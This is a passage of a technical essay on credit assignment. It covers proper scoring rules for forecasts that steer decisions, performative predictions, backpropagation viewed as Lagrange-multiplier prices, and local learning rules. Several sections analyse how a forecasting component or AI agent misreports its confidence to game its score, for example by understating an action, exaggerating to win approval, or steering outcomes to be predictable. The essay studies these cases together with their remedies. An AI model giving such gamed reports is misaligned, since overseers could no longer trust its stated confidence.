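The honesty guarantee for the garden network required that the reports not change the outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules relies on this assumption, which McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. The assumption often fails for a component inside a larger system, because the rest of the system acts on its reports.

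### A forecast that picks the action

Suppose a system can take one of two actions. The first succeeds with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.05. A component that knows both probabilities reports a forecast for each action, and the system takes the action with the higher forecast. The designer sees whether that action succeeded and uses the Brier score to score only the forecast for that action, since nobody finds out what the other action would have done.

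| Report for first action | Report for second action | Action taken | Component's expected score | System's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | first | −0.2400 | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | second | −0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | second | −0.4700 | 0.05 |

An honest forecast of $q$ has an expected Brier loss of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.24 for the first action and 0.0475 for the second. The second action almost always fails, so its result is easy to predict. If the component reports 0.04 for the first action instead of 0.6, the system chooses the second action. This cuts the component's expected loss by four-fifths but lowers the system's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.05. The logarithmic rule creates the same incentive, with expected losses of 0.673 and 0.199 for honest forecasts of the two actions.

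Overstating the second action, as in the last row, would also change the system's choice, but it would lower the component's score because the system tests that forecast. Understating the first action does not lower its score. It is also undetectable from the records, because the system never tries the first action, and the second succeeds 5% of the time, exactly as forecast.

Markets can create a different motive for the same kind of lie. In Hanson's original proposal for decision markets, traders forecast the result of each possible action, and the market cancels the bets on actions that nobody takes. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader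 agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3.

If the trader reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because the report left the wind forecast unchanged. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The trader gains by steering the company towards the action with the worst existing forecast, even though solar and wind are about equally hard to predict.

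### Giving every action a chance

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the system chooses its action deterministically, no scoring rule can make it strictly best for a component to report honestly about every action. The component's beliefs about an action the system will certainly not take don't affect its expected score, so the score can't reward honesty about them.

The remedy in Chen and colleagues has two parts. The system takes every action with some positive probability, whatever the forecasts are, a property known as full support. The designer then divides the score by the probability of the action that the system took. Let $\phi_a$ be the probability of taking action $a$, $p_a$ the component's forecast for it and $q_a$ the component's belief. Write $s(p_a, q_a)$ for the expected score of that forecast under a strictly proper rule. The component's expected payment is

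$$\sum_a \phi_a \cdot \frac{s(p_a, q_a)}{\phi_a} = \sum_a s(p_a, q_a).$$

The probabilities cancel, even if they depend on the forecasts. The component can still change which action the system is likely to take, but this no longer changes its expected payment. The average payment is the same as if the designer had tested every action, and each term is highest at $p_a = q_a$. Chen and colleagues compare the designer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any.

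In the two-action example, suppose the system takes the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. With the division, an honest component has an expected loss of 0.2875, and reporting 0.04 for the first action adds $(0.6 - 0.04)^2$, or about 0.314. Without the division, an honest component would have an expected loss of 0.221, and reporting 0.04 would reduce it to 0.098, so randomising alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

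The drawback is that the payment varies more as the system takes the less promising action more rarely. If the system takes an action with probability $\phi$ and the score before dividing by $\phi$ is $S$, that action contributes $\mathbb{E}[S^2]/\phi$ to the average squared payment. The next table assumes honest reports, so the expected score is −0.2875 in every row.

| Chance of taking second action | System's chance of success | Standard deviation of score | Largest possible loss |
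|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.37 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.63 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.595 | 2.01 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 0.599 | 6.38 | 903 |

Reducing the chance of the second action from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the system's success rate by about five percentage points. It also multiplies the variance by about 100, so a learner needs about 100 times as many trials to estimate the expected score with the same precision. In the last row, the second action succeeds once in 20,000 trials on average, so a component could train for a long time without seeing a success. Those rare successes account for about 95% of the expected loss on that action.

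Human forecasters might also doubt that a decision maker would take an action that everyone expects to fail. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the decision rule as long as they trust that it gives every action a nonzero chance of being chosen. In a learning system, the designer can build the random choice into the software. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that hold different information and learn from scores of this kind. They report that the agents can learn to solve a contextual bandit problem, in which the best action depends on the situation and the agents see the result of only the action taken.

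### Keeping the choice deterministic

A designer who needs only a good choice and an honest forecast for the chosen action can avoid the random tests. Suppose the component receives its Brier score plus a bonus of 1 whenever the action succeeds. If it forecasts honestly, its expected total is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, which is 0.36 for the first action and 0.0025 for the second. The component therefore does best by getting the system to take the first action and reporting 0.6 for it. The bonus in effect adds the externality that the Brier score left out. A bonus just over 0.35 would be enough in this example, but it must be at least 1 to rank every pair of actions correctly.

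Chen and colleagues call this kind of rule a recommendation rule, and they show that one exists for any decision maker who wants to maximise an expected value. The forecast for the rejected action can still be wrong, because the component only has to keep it below 0.6. Their result also covers only one adviser, and they leave open how to divide credit among several.

Another approach is to make two forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum scores, under which one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two components know the chances in the example, the system averages their forecasts and takes the action with the higher average, and each component receives its own Brier score minus the other's. If both are honest, each has an expected score of zero. If one reports 0 for the first action, the average is still 0.3, so the system takes that action and the dishonest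 component has an expected loss of 0.36. It could switch the system to the second action only by overstating that action's chances enough to lose at least 0.25 in expectation. A component no longer gains by steering the system towards an easier prediction, because the other component benefits equally.

The paper proves that, with two forecasters and certain conditions on the decision maker's preferences, this combination rewards a correct choice and an honest forecast for it. A different decision rule makes honesty strictly best for every action. It picks an action the forecasters disagree about if there is one, and otherwise picks the best action. In a neural network, this would require at least two components with the knowledge to make the same forecasts.

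*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats randomisation and zero-sum scores as interchangeable ways to get an outcome that the adviser can't influence. It also lists proxy outcomes, which replace the result of the decision with something the decision doesn't affect.

These remedies assume that the designer controls all of the component's reward, but a component may also benefit from the decision itself. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an AI agent that reports its confidence before acting and gains from approval. Suppose its true chance of success is 0.7 and approval requires a report of 0.8. Reporting 0.8 worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01, so it will exaggerate if approval is worth more than that. If the chance of approval instead rises in proportion to the report, the best report exceeds the truth by half the ratio of the value of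 approval to the weight on the Brier score. Small exaggerations are hard to detect from past results, because the number of observations needed to detect one of size $\Delta$ grows as $1/\Delta^2$.

The agent is scored on every task in this model, so missing outcomes aren't the cause. Lovén and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' correction doesn't apply here because the designer can't divide a benefit that comes from approval itself. They also prove that policy-gradient training under the Brier score moves an agent away from the honest report, even if it starts there, for certain smooth distributions of reports. They report that an experiment with 540 configurations of an open-weight language model supported all five hypotheses they tested, and that the results held in two other model families.

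### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also affect an event when no decision-maker is using it to choose an action. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI whose prediction of a bank run leads readers to withdraw their money. Forecasts that influence the event they predict are called performative predictions.

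Let $f(p)$ be the probability of the event after a report of $p$. A report is a fixed point if $f(p) = p$, meaning it is accurate once people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. Suppose $f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p$, so that raising the report by 0.1 makes the event 0.04 more likely. The only fixed point is 0.6, with an expected Brier loss of 0.240. But a report of 0.8 makes the probability 0.68 and lowers the expected loss to 0.232, so the component gets a better expected score for a forecast that is off by 0.12.

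The slope of the expected Brier score shows why:

$$\underbrace{2\,(f(p) - p)}_{\text{accuracy}} + \underbrace{f'(p)\,(2p - 1)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The accuracy term moves the report towards the actual probability and is zero at a fixed point. The steering term comes from the forecast's influence on the event and moves the report towards values that make the event more predictable. At the fixed point of 0.6, the steering term is $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, so a higher report increases the score. The two terms cancel at 0.8. Oesterheld and colleagues derive a similar split for any differentiable proper scoring rule. They prove that if $f$ is drawn from a suitably smooth random family, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is zero.

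They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using randomly generated linear functions for $f$. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. The functions didn't model real situations, so this result shows only that sizeable errors don't require an unusual case.

For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can make the error as small as desired by using a different proper scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use one whose penalty for a small misreport grows exponentially with the reported probability. If such a rule reduced the error in the example from 0.12 to 0.01, a small misreport near 2/3 would lower the expected score nearly 800 times as much as one near 1/2. A component trained with this rule might therefore learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2.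 Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similar guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every $f$ within a given limit on influence.

Fixed points can also have very different consequences. In the bank-run example, $f$ has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Honest reports of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier loss of 0.09, so the expected loss is the same whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail. The best-scoring report is that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely and reduces the expected loss to 0.054.

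Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training a forecaster without the steering term. The forecaster makes a report, the designer records the outcome, and the forecaster updates its report as if the report had not affected the outcome. If it fully adjusts to the observed probability each time, an initial report of 0.8 in the linear example is followed by 0.68, 0.632 and 0.613, and the reports converge to 0.6. Ordinary supervised learning on recorded outcomes works this way, whereas reinforcement learning on the same score would include the steering term.

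This procedure removes the incentive to choose among fixed points, but the starting point still affects which one the report approaches. In the bank-run example, a report that starts at 0.55 falls towards 0.1, while one that starts at 0.65 rises towards 0.9. An honest report here is one that is correct given its own effects, so it can't be used to establish whether the bank would have failed without the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small weight, because no trader can do much to steer the outcome.

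*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* extends scoring rules to forecasts that give a separate probability for each possible action. If a report affects the outcome only through the action, the true probability for each action doesn't depend on the report, so a correct forecast always exists. The component can still influence which of its probabilities the designer can check, which was the problem in the two-action example.

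### The gradient gap

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski uses the term "gradient gap" for a difference between predictions and actions. Prediction gets gradients "for free", in his words, because the outcome can correct it. Action doesn't get them this way because the alternatives go untested, and even an action with a good result may need to change if an alternative was better.

Demski concludes that a system cannot learn to act without help from something that has learned to predict. In actor-critic learning, for example, a critic learns to estimate total future reward, and an actor learns from changes in that estimate. He finds this division unsatisfying because the part that predicts then needs protection from the goals of the part that acts.

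Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, seem to contradict his claim. Suppose the system takes each action half the time and must determine whether to take the first more often. After each trial, it records +2 if the first action succeeded, −2 if the second succeeded and 0 after a failure. The average is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 0.55$, the difference between the two chances of success. Because the average is positive, the system learns to take the first action more often, without a critic and without observing both actions' results in the same trial. The 2 comes from dividing by the probability of the action, as in Chen and colleagues' scoring rule.

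Demski accepts that these methods can follow the gradient on average. He compares them to a company that gives its chief executive a share of the quarter's profit without knowing whether the executive deserves it. Some rewards reinforce bad decisions, but the errors cancel over time. He still objects that the estimates are much noisier and that the system apparently has to face the same situations repeatedly, though he is unsure which assumptions the methods need.

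Even in this small example, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.0, nearly twice the difference it measures. But his claim that learning to act requires a predictor is too strong for a network whose designer supplies many training examples from the same source. It is more persuasive for an animal or a company that may face an important decision only once.

Feedback on predictions is also incomplete when forecasts influence outcomes. In the linear example, the outcomes that follow a report of 0.6 show whether that forecast was accurate, but not how likely the event would have been after a report of 0.7. A component needs to know the latter to calculate the steering term. If it learns only from this feedback, it gets no signal that would teach it to manipulate the event, so the missing information helps keep its reports honest.

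The feedback can't correct a forecast that the system never tests. Suppose the component in the two-action example has no incentive to mislead but starts with forecasts of 0.04 and 0.05. The system always takes the second action, and the results confirm the forecast of 0.05. The first forecast stays at 0.04 even though the first action succeeds 60% of the time, and the system has to try that action occasionally to find this out. Balduzzi's silent neuron gets stuck in a similar way.

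## Is backpropagation a system of prices?

A designer who knows every equation between a component and the global score can calculate how a small change in the component would affect the score without making the change. Backpropagation does this calculation. In the rainfall network, the number it computed for the hidden unit could be read as a price. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximising a quantity under constraints, make that interpretation exact.

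### Errors as multipliers

Take a chain with one hidden unit. The input $x$ is 1, the first weight $w$ is 2 and the second weight $v$ is 3, so the hidden output $h$ is 2 and the final output $y$ is 6. The target is 5. The loss is half the squared error, or 0.5, and the global score is its negative, $G = -\tfrac{1}{2}(y-5)^2 = -0.5$.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation* (1988), Yann LeCun treated a network's equations as constraints on its activities. For the chain, the constraints are $h = wx$ and $y = vh$. The method lets $h$ and $y$ take any value and attaches a multiplier to each constraint:

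$$\Lambda = G(y) + p_h\,(wx - h) + p_y\,(vh - y).$$

As long as the network obeys its equations, both brackets are zero and $\Lambda$ equals the global score, whatever the multipliers are. We can therefore choose multipliers for which a small change in $h$ or $y$ has no effect on $\Lambda$. Setting those two slopes to zero gives

$$p_y = 5 - y = -1, \qquad p_h = v\,p_y = -3.$$

This is the backward pass, with the sign reversed because $G$ is a score rather than a loss. Setting the slopes in $p_h$ and $p_y$ to zero returns the network's equations, which make up the forward pass. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) likewise describes the forward pass as enforcing the constraints and the backward pass as then computing their multipliers.

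The effects of small changes in $h$ and $y$ on $\Lambda$ now cancel out, so each weight affects $\Lambda$ only where it appears directly. The slope is $p_h x = -3$ for $w$ and $p_y h = -2$ for $v$, as in backpropagation. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) connects this step with envelope theorems, which economists use to find how a parameter changes the best achievable result without tracking how every choice responds.

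To see why $p_h$ is a price, suppose the hidden unit's output rises by 0.01 for free. The final output becomes 6.03 and the global score falls by about 0.03. At that rate, an extra unit of $h$ is worth −3 to the system, so the price is a charge.

The prices also reduce computation. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 units each, $10^{18}$ paths lead from one unit in the first hidden layer to a single output. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the multipliers make it unnecessary to add up those paths, because each layer's prices can be computed from the next layer's. The hidden layers need only 1,000 prices, one per unit.

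### Why a price differs from a contribution

The hidden unit's price depends on how much it already produces. The table keeps $v$ at 3.

| Hidden output | Final output | Loss | Price of hidden output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | +15 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | +6 |
| 1.67 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | −3 |

At the current output of 2, the negative price correctly indicates that the unit should produce slightly less. But removing the unit would raise the loss from 0.5 to 12.5, so its marginal contribution is +12. Multiplying the price by the whole output would wrongly predict that removal improves the score by 6. At the ideal output of 1.67, the price is zero although the unit's contribution is at its largest. Similarly, another litre of water is worth little to a household with a running tap, even though the household couldn't manage without water.

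A price is therefore a poor guide to which units to delete or how to divide credit among them, though it is a good guide to small changes in the weights. A gradient step of size 0.01 changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98 and reduces the loss to 0.38, but a step of 0.2 in the same direction changes them to 1.4 and 2.6 and raises the loss to 0.92.

### A game with the global score as its potential

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, uses these prices to coordinate agents with private costs. The work is a single-author preprint from December 2025, revised in November 2026. A planner knows how the agents' actions $x_1, \dots, x_N$ determine a system loss $L$, but only agent $i$ knows its own cost $C_i(x_i)$. The global loss is $L$ plus all the costs. Each agent receives a payment in the Groves form,

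$$t_i = -L(x_i, x_{-i}) + k_i(x_{-i}),$$

where $k_i$ doesn't depend on the agent's own action. The agent's payoff is $t_i - C_i(x_i)$. As with a difference reward, if the agent alone changes its action, its payoff rises by exactly as much as the global loss falls.

A game with this property is an exact potential game. One function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever only that player changes its action. Grassi's potential is the global score, which is the negative of the global loss. Difference rewards also create potential games, and their equilibria can be poor, as in the coin example, where both components stay silent.

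Grassi excludes such traps by assuming that the global loss is smooth and jointly strictly convex. Joint strict convexity means that, for any two different combinations of actions, the combination halfway between them has a loss below the average of their losses. Under these conditions, if no agent can reduce the global loss alone, no joint change can reduce it either. The game therefore has one equilibrium, which is the global optimum.

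His example is an assembly line with two agents who choose $x_1$ and $x_2$. The system loss is $(x_1 + x_2 - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is the target. The first agent also bears a private cost of $\lambda x_1^2$, and the second bears none. The planner sends both agents the same price, $2(Y - x_1 - x_2)$, and the first agent subtracts its marginal cost of $2\lambda x_1$. Suppose $Y = 10$, $\lambda = 0.5$, and the agents start at $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$ and take steps of size 0.1.

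| Round | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Price | First agent's marginal cost | Global loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 4.20 | 3.60 | 4.40 | 4.20 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 4.22 | 4.04 | 3.48 | 4.22 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 3.13 | 5.98 | 1.77 | 3.13 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 9.33 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.2 |

The first agent initially produces more because the price exceeds its marginal cost. As the second agent makes up the shortfall, the price falls and the first agent cuts back. They approach the optimum, where the first agent produces nothing and the second produces 10, without the planner ever learning $\lambda$.

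This example doesn't show what the payments add, because the equilibrium would be the same if each agent bore half the system loss plus its own cost. The second agent can close the gap for free. If the second agent also has a cost of $0.5x_2^2$, both agents produce 4 under Grassi's payments and the global loss is 20. Under equal shares, both produce 3.33 and the loss is 22.2. The difference grows when more agents share the loss. In a numerical test with 100 identical agents, Grassi reports a loss 9.1 times lower than under equal shares. In two other tests, it was 1.6 and 1.4 times lower.

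Not knowing the agents' costs does cause the planner one difficulty. If all agents adjust at once, the planner must choose a step size small enough to prevent overshooting, which requires an upper bound on how sharply their costs curve. In the original assembly line, with a step size of 0.2, the process converges when $\lambda$ is 0.5 but diverges when $\lambda$ is 5.

### What the guarantee leaves out

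Grassi states several limits. The smoothness assumption rules out discrete actions. Honesty about costs isn't a dominant strategy, since agents choose actions without reporting costs and each agent's best action depends on what the others do. Like other Groves payments, the payments here don't balance the budget.

He also doesn't analyse manipulation while the agents are still adjusting, such as when one agent stops early so that the others adjust around it. In the version with two costs, for example, the first agent's payoff at the optimum is −12 if the planner sets the $k_i$ terms to zero. If that agent stops at 2 instead, the second agent's best response is to produce 5.33. The first agent's payoff then improves to −9.1, but the global loss rises from 20 to 23.3. This is consistent with the equilibrium result, which compares one agent's actions while the other agent's action stays fixed.

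For neural networks, the requirement of joint strict convexity is the most serious limit, because even the two-weight chain violates it. Weights of 1 and 5 give an output of 5 and no loss, as do weights of 5 and 1. Halfway between these two pairs, weights of 3 and 3 give an output of 9 and a loss of 8. If both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so the chain is in equilibrium with a loss of 12.5. The potential still exists, but its equilibria need not be good. In Grassi's test with a non-convex loss, the agents reached a result 45% better than under equal shares but 62% above the lowest possible loss.

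### Kickback

An earlier algorithm, Kickback, was designed to give neurons a price that is easier to compute. In *Kickback cuts Backprop's red-tape*, Balduzzi, Vanchinathan and Buhmann (2015) studied networks of rectifiers, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and negative rectifiers, which reverse the sign of that output. They prove that backpropagation updates each hidden unit as if the unit were maximising its own output multiplied by its current price.

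They also prove that, for any sequence of prices, a unit can learn so that its average loss on the inputs that make it fire approaches that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. The gap shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of times the unit fires. The result holds even if the prices are wrong, so a unit could become very good at earning rewards for harmful output.

In a network with a single output, the correct price of a hidden unit is the output's price times the unit's total influence on the output. In the chain, this is −1 × 3. In a deeper network, the total influence is a sum over every path from the unit to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Kickback keeps the output's price, which the system can broadcast to every unit. It replaces the total influence with the unit's influence on the next layer alone, so units no longer have to send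 error signals to one another.

Suppose a hidden unit feeds two active positive rectifiers with weights of 2 and 1, and these feed the output with weights of 1 and 3. The unit's total influence on the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Kickback uses 2 + 1 = 3, which has the wrong size but the right sign. If the sign is right for every hidden unit, each weight moves in the same direction as under backpropagation, so a small enough step improves the global score.

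Balduzzi and colleagues call a network coherent if every hidden unit has a positive influence on the next layer, and their Theorem 4 states that Kickback improves a coherent network. Coherence is too weak a condition to guarantee this. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two others with weights 2 and −1, and those two feed the output with weights 0.1 and 1. All three units have a positive influence on the next layer (1, 0.1 and 1), so the network is coherent. But the first unit's total influence on the output is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 1 = −0.8, so Kickback moves its weights in the wrong direction. If that unit's inputs are large enough, the harm from this update outweighs the benefit of the correct updates elsewhere.

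A stronger condition in the same paper ensures that the signs always agree. It requires all weights into positive rectifiers to be positive and all weights into negative rectifiers to be negative, so no path has a negative influence. The condition is local, since the required sign of each weight depends only on the type of unit it feeds, but it restricts what the network can compute.

The experiments used six regression tasks with data from two robots, with 44,484 training examples per task for one robot and 12,000 for the other. The networks had three hidden layers of 10, 100 and 200 units and two output units, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the initial weights met the stronger condition, Kickback almost exactly matched backpropagation on all six tasks. With unrestricted initial weights, Kickback failed to converge on one task and oscillated on another.

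The researchers didn't enforce the condition during training. When the initial weights met it, coherence stayed above 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. The coherence measure also adds up each unit's influence on the next layer, so it could miss the kind of error in the example with a weight of −1.

Kickback also had two extra settings that rescaled the feedback to the earlier layers. Tuning them usually made the feedback about as large, on average, as backpropagation's. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair because of these settings, which let Kickback outperform backpropagation on one task. They hadn't extended Kickback to classification with several classes. In these 2015 regression experiments, a crude price was enough when the signs were mostly right and tuning corrected the sizes.

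### Firms in a supply chain

Markets also pass prices backwards. In *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (2018), John Wentworth describes three firms that turn natural gas into ethylene, ethylene into plastic, and plastic into food containers. Suppose that at current production levels, one more unit of gas yields 0.25 units of ethylene, one more unit of ethylene yields 0.5 units of plastic, and one more unit of plastic yields 1.5 containers. If a container sells for 1, the last firm will buy plastic until another unit costs 1.5. The price of ethylene is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and the price of gas is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. Backpropagation would calculate the same three numbers as the derivatives of container output with respect to plastic, ethylene and gas.

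The argument assumes that the market is in equilibrium and that each firm is too small to affect prices. Wentworth notes that markets out of equilibrium behave more like an unusual form of gradient descent based on local information.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, extend the price calculation to markets with several goods. Once the pattern of trade is fixed, a firm that knows the prices of its outputs can use the chain rule to find what its inputs are worth. They call this relationship between backpropagation and markets in equilibrium "suggestive".

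Their formal theorem states only that, for any fully connected network of rectifiers, some market performs the same forward calculation. The proof starts with the finished network and gives wealth only to traders whose actions match its layers, so it doesn't show that trading would discover those layers. The market's training procedure transfers wealth between traders without using backpropagation.

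A later forum post by one of the two, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, does prove a result about learning. It treats each layer as a firm in a chain and each neuron's output as a separate good. If the posted prices are the correct multipliers, a firm that adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises its own profit makes the same update as backpropagation. In the two-weight chain, the first firm produces $h = w$ at a price of −3. Its profit is $-3w$, which has the same slope in $w$ as the global score, −3.

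The match holds only for a small adjustment. A firm that maximised its profit at a fixed price of −3 would reduce $w$ without limit, although the global score is highest at $w = 1.67$. In the supply chain, diminishing returns would normally limit how far a firm expands or shrinks, but this unit's output is proportional to its weight. The system therefore has to recalculate the price after each step. Grassi's payment avoids the problem because it covers the agent's whole effect on the system loss, while the price gives only the slope of that effect.

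For a fixed network, it is a theorem that the correct prices are backpropagation's gradients, and that small steps towards higher profit at those prices reproduce backpropagation's updates. The claim that competing components would find these prices by trading is still an analogy. According to the forum post, its model of market dynamics was chosen because it felt right, and a proper justification would have to derive the dynamics from agents pursuing their own objectives.

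### Where the price comes from

Economists have proposed ways to find prices without a central calculation. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) traces the idea from Walras in 1874 to Lange, who suggested in 1936 that a planning board could raise prices where shortages appeared and lower them where surpluses built up. Marra, Tiezzi and colleagues (2020) apply a related method to neural networks. Their algorithm, Local Propagation, adjusts the weights, the neurons' outputs and the multipliers together, using only local updates, until the network satisfies its equations.

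With the two-weight chain's weights fixed, this kind of search resembles Lange's board. The price of the hidden output rises if the next unit uses more of it than $wx$ supplies, and falls if the unit uses less. The unit increases its use when the output's value to it, $v\,p_y$, exceeds the price. With small enough steps, the search settles at $h = 2$, $y = 6$ and prices of −3 and −1. *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026) confirms that, in general, the multipliers follow backpropagation's recursion where a network satisfies its equations and the optimality conditions, even if the method adds a quadratic penalty for breaking the equations.

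This removes the separate backward pass, but error information still has to travel back through the same connections, now over many rounds. The prices are unreliable until the search settles.

A network also gains less from prices than an economy does. One price for steel can coordinate thousands of buyers who know nothing about one another. In a neural network, each hidden unit needs its own price for each training example, so one pass through 50,000 examples with 1,000 hidden units requires 50 million prices.

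In an economy, prices also let a planner leave private costs to the people who know them. Grassi says that if all costs are public and the planner can assign every action, his scheme has no informational advantage and reduces to distributed computation. Someone training a neural network is usually in that position. The hidden unit in the chain has no cost of its own, so the externality is its entire effect on the global score. Its correct price is therefore the global gradient at its output, which local learning rules are designed to avoid sending. Such rules must either estimate the price from a signal that is easier to obtain, as Kickback does, or train each component on a different score.

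## Do separate local objectives lower the global loss?

A designer who trains each component on its own score no longer has to send it the correct price, but the resulting updates may not help the network. Let $u$ be the list of changes that a learning rule makes to all the parameters at once, and $\nabla G$ the gradient of the global score. A step of size $\eta$ changes the global score by approximately

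$$\eta\,\nabla G \cdot u.$$

This inner product multiplies each parameter's slope by its change and adds up the results. If it is positive, a small enough step raises the global score and so lowers the global loss. If it is negative, even a small step raises the loss.

In the two-weight chain, with weights of 2 and 3 and a target of 5, the negative gradient is (−3, −2). Suppose a local rule proposes the update (−1, 0.5). Its inner product with the negative gradient is 3 − 1 = 2, so the update passes the test even though the second weight moves the wrong way. A step of size 0.1 reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.32, but as with backpropagation, too large a step overshoots the target. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* derives a formula for the best step size. The best step is larger when the loss is steeper and when the update is closer to the direction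 of steepest descent, and smaller when the loss curves upwards more sharply along the update.

### Effective rules as transformed gradients

Any rule of the form $u = P\,\nabla G$ passes the test if the matrix $P$ is positive definite, meaning that it is symmetric and $z \cdot Pz > 0$ for every nonzero vector $z$. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, prove the converse, that if an update passes the test, some positive-definite matrix turns the gradient into that update. These rules are called natural gradient descent. They follow the steepest path under a measure of distance that can weight some directions more heavily than others.

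The proof constructs the matrix. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be vectors that span all the directions perpendicular to $u$, and define

$$M = \frac{\nabla G\,\nabla G^{\top}}{\nabla G \cdot u} + \sum_i a_i a_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $u$ eliminates the sum and leaves $\nabla G$. Because the denominator is positive, $M$ is positive definite, and its inverse is the required $P$. For the update in the chain, one such matrix gives

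$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -1.75 \\ -1.75 & 2.375 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The −1.75 entries mix the two weights' gradients, so the second weight can move against its own gradient. The theorem therefore applies to the update as a whole and doesn't imply that each component improves the global score.

The result assumes a differentiable loss and continuous or sufficiently small updates. The loss can rise temporarily as long as it falls over some period, but the matrix then applies to the average loss over that period. For random updates, the result describes the average update. Shoji and colleagues conjecture that any sequence of updates that improves a loss overall can take this form. They cite Richards and Kording's 2023 essay *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, whose title makes a similar claim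 about biology.

The theorem helps little in choosing a rule, because it assumes that the rule works. Calculating the matrix also requires the global gradient, which a local rule is meant to do without, and the matrix generally changes as the network learns. The existence of a matrix also doesn't mean that learning is efficient. The update in the chain is about 60 degrees from the gradient, so any suitable matrix must stretch some direction at least 14 times as much as another. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, that ratio grows without limit.

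Whether brains follow gradients is a separate, empirical question. *Curl Descent* (2025) notes that direct evidence of gradient-based learning in biological circuits is still lacking. A conference abstract of the same work (2025) reports that some network architectures can learn robustly under rules that don't follow a gradient. This finding is compatible with Shoji and colleagues' theorem if the rules reduce the loss, since an update can lower a loss without being the gradient of any function.

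### A layer that passes on the wrong bit

A sensible local score can fail the inner-product test. Suppose a first layer sees two bits, $b_1$ and $b_3$, but can pass only one of them to the second layer, which also receives a bit $b_2$ directly. The bits $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent fair coin tosses, and the label is their exclusive-or. The bit $b_3$ matches the label 60% of the time, whatever the other two are. The designer rewards the first layer for passing on the bit that best predicts the label.

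| Bit passed on | Accuracy from that bit alone | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 50% | 100% |
| $b_3$ | 60% | 60% |

The first layer selects $b_3$, and training the second layer cannot recover the missing information. Like a single coin in the earlier forecasting example, $b_1$ is useful only in combination, where it is decisive.

To apply the test, suppose the first layer passes on $b_3$ with probability $p$ and $b_1$ otherwise, and the second layer's input identifies which bit was passed. The local score is $0.5 + 0.1p$ and the global score is $1 - 0.4p$. The product of their slopes is −0.04, so every step that raises the local score lowers the global score.

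The designer could fix this by scoring the first layer on how well its bit and $b_2$ together predict the label, but would need to know that the second layer has $b_2$. Alternatively, a wider first layer could send both $b_1$ and $b_3$. Its local score would not reward including $b_1$, but the layer would no longer have to discard $b_1$ to make room for $b_3$.

### Layer-wise losses

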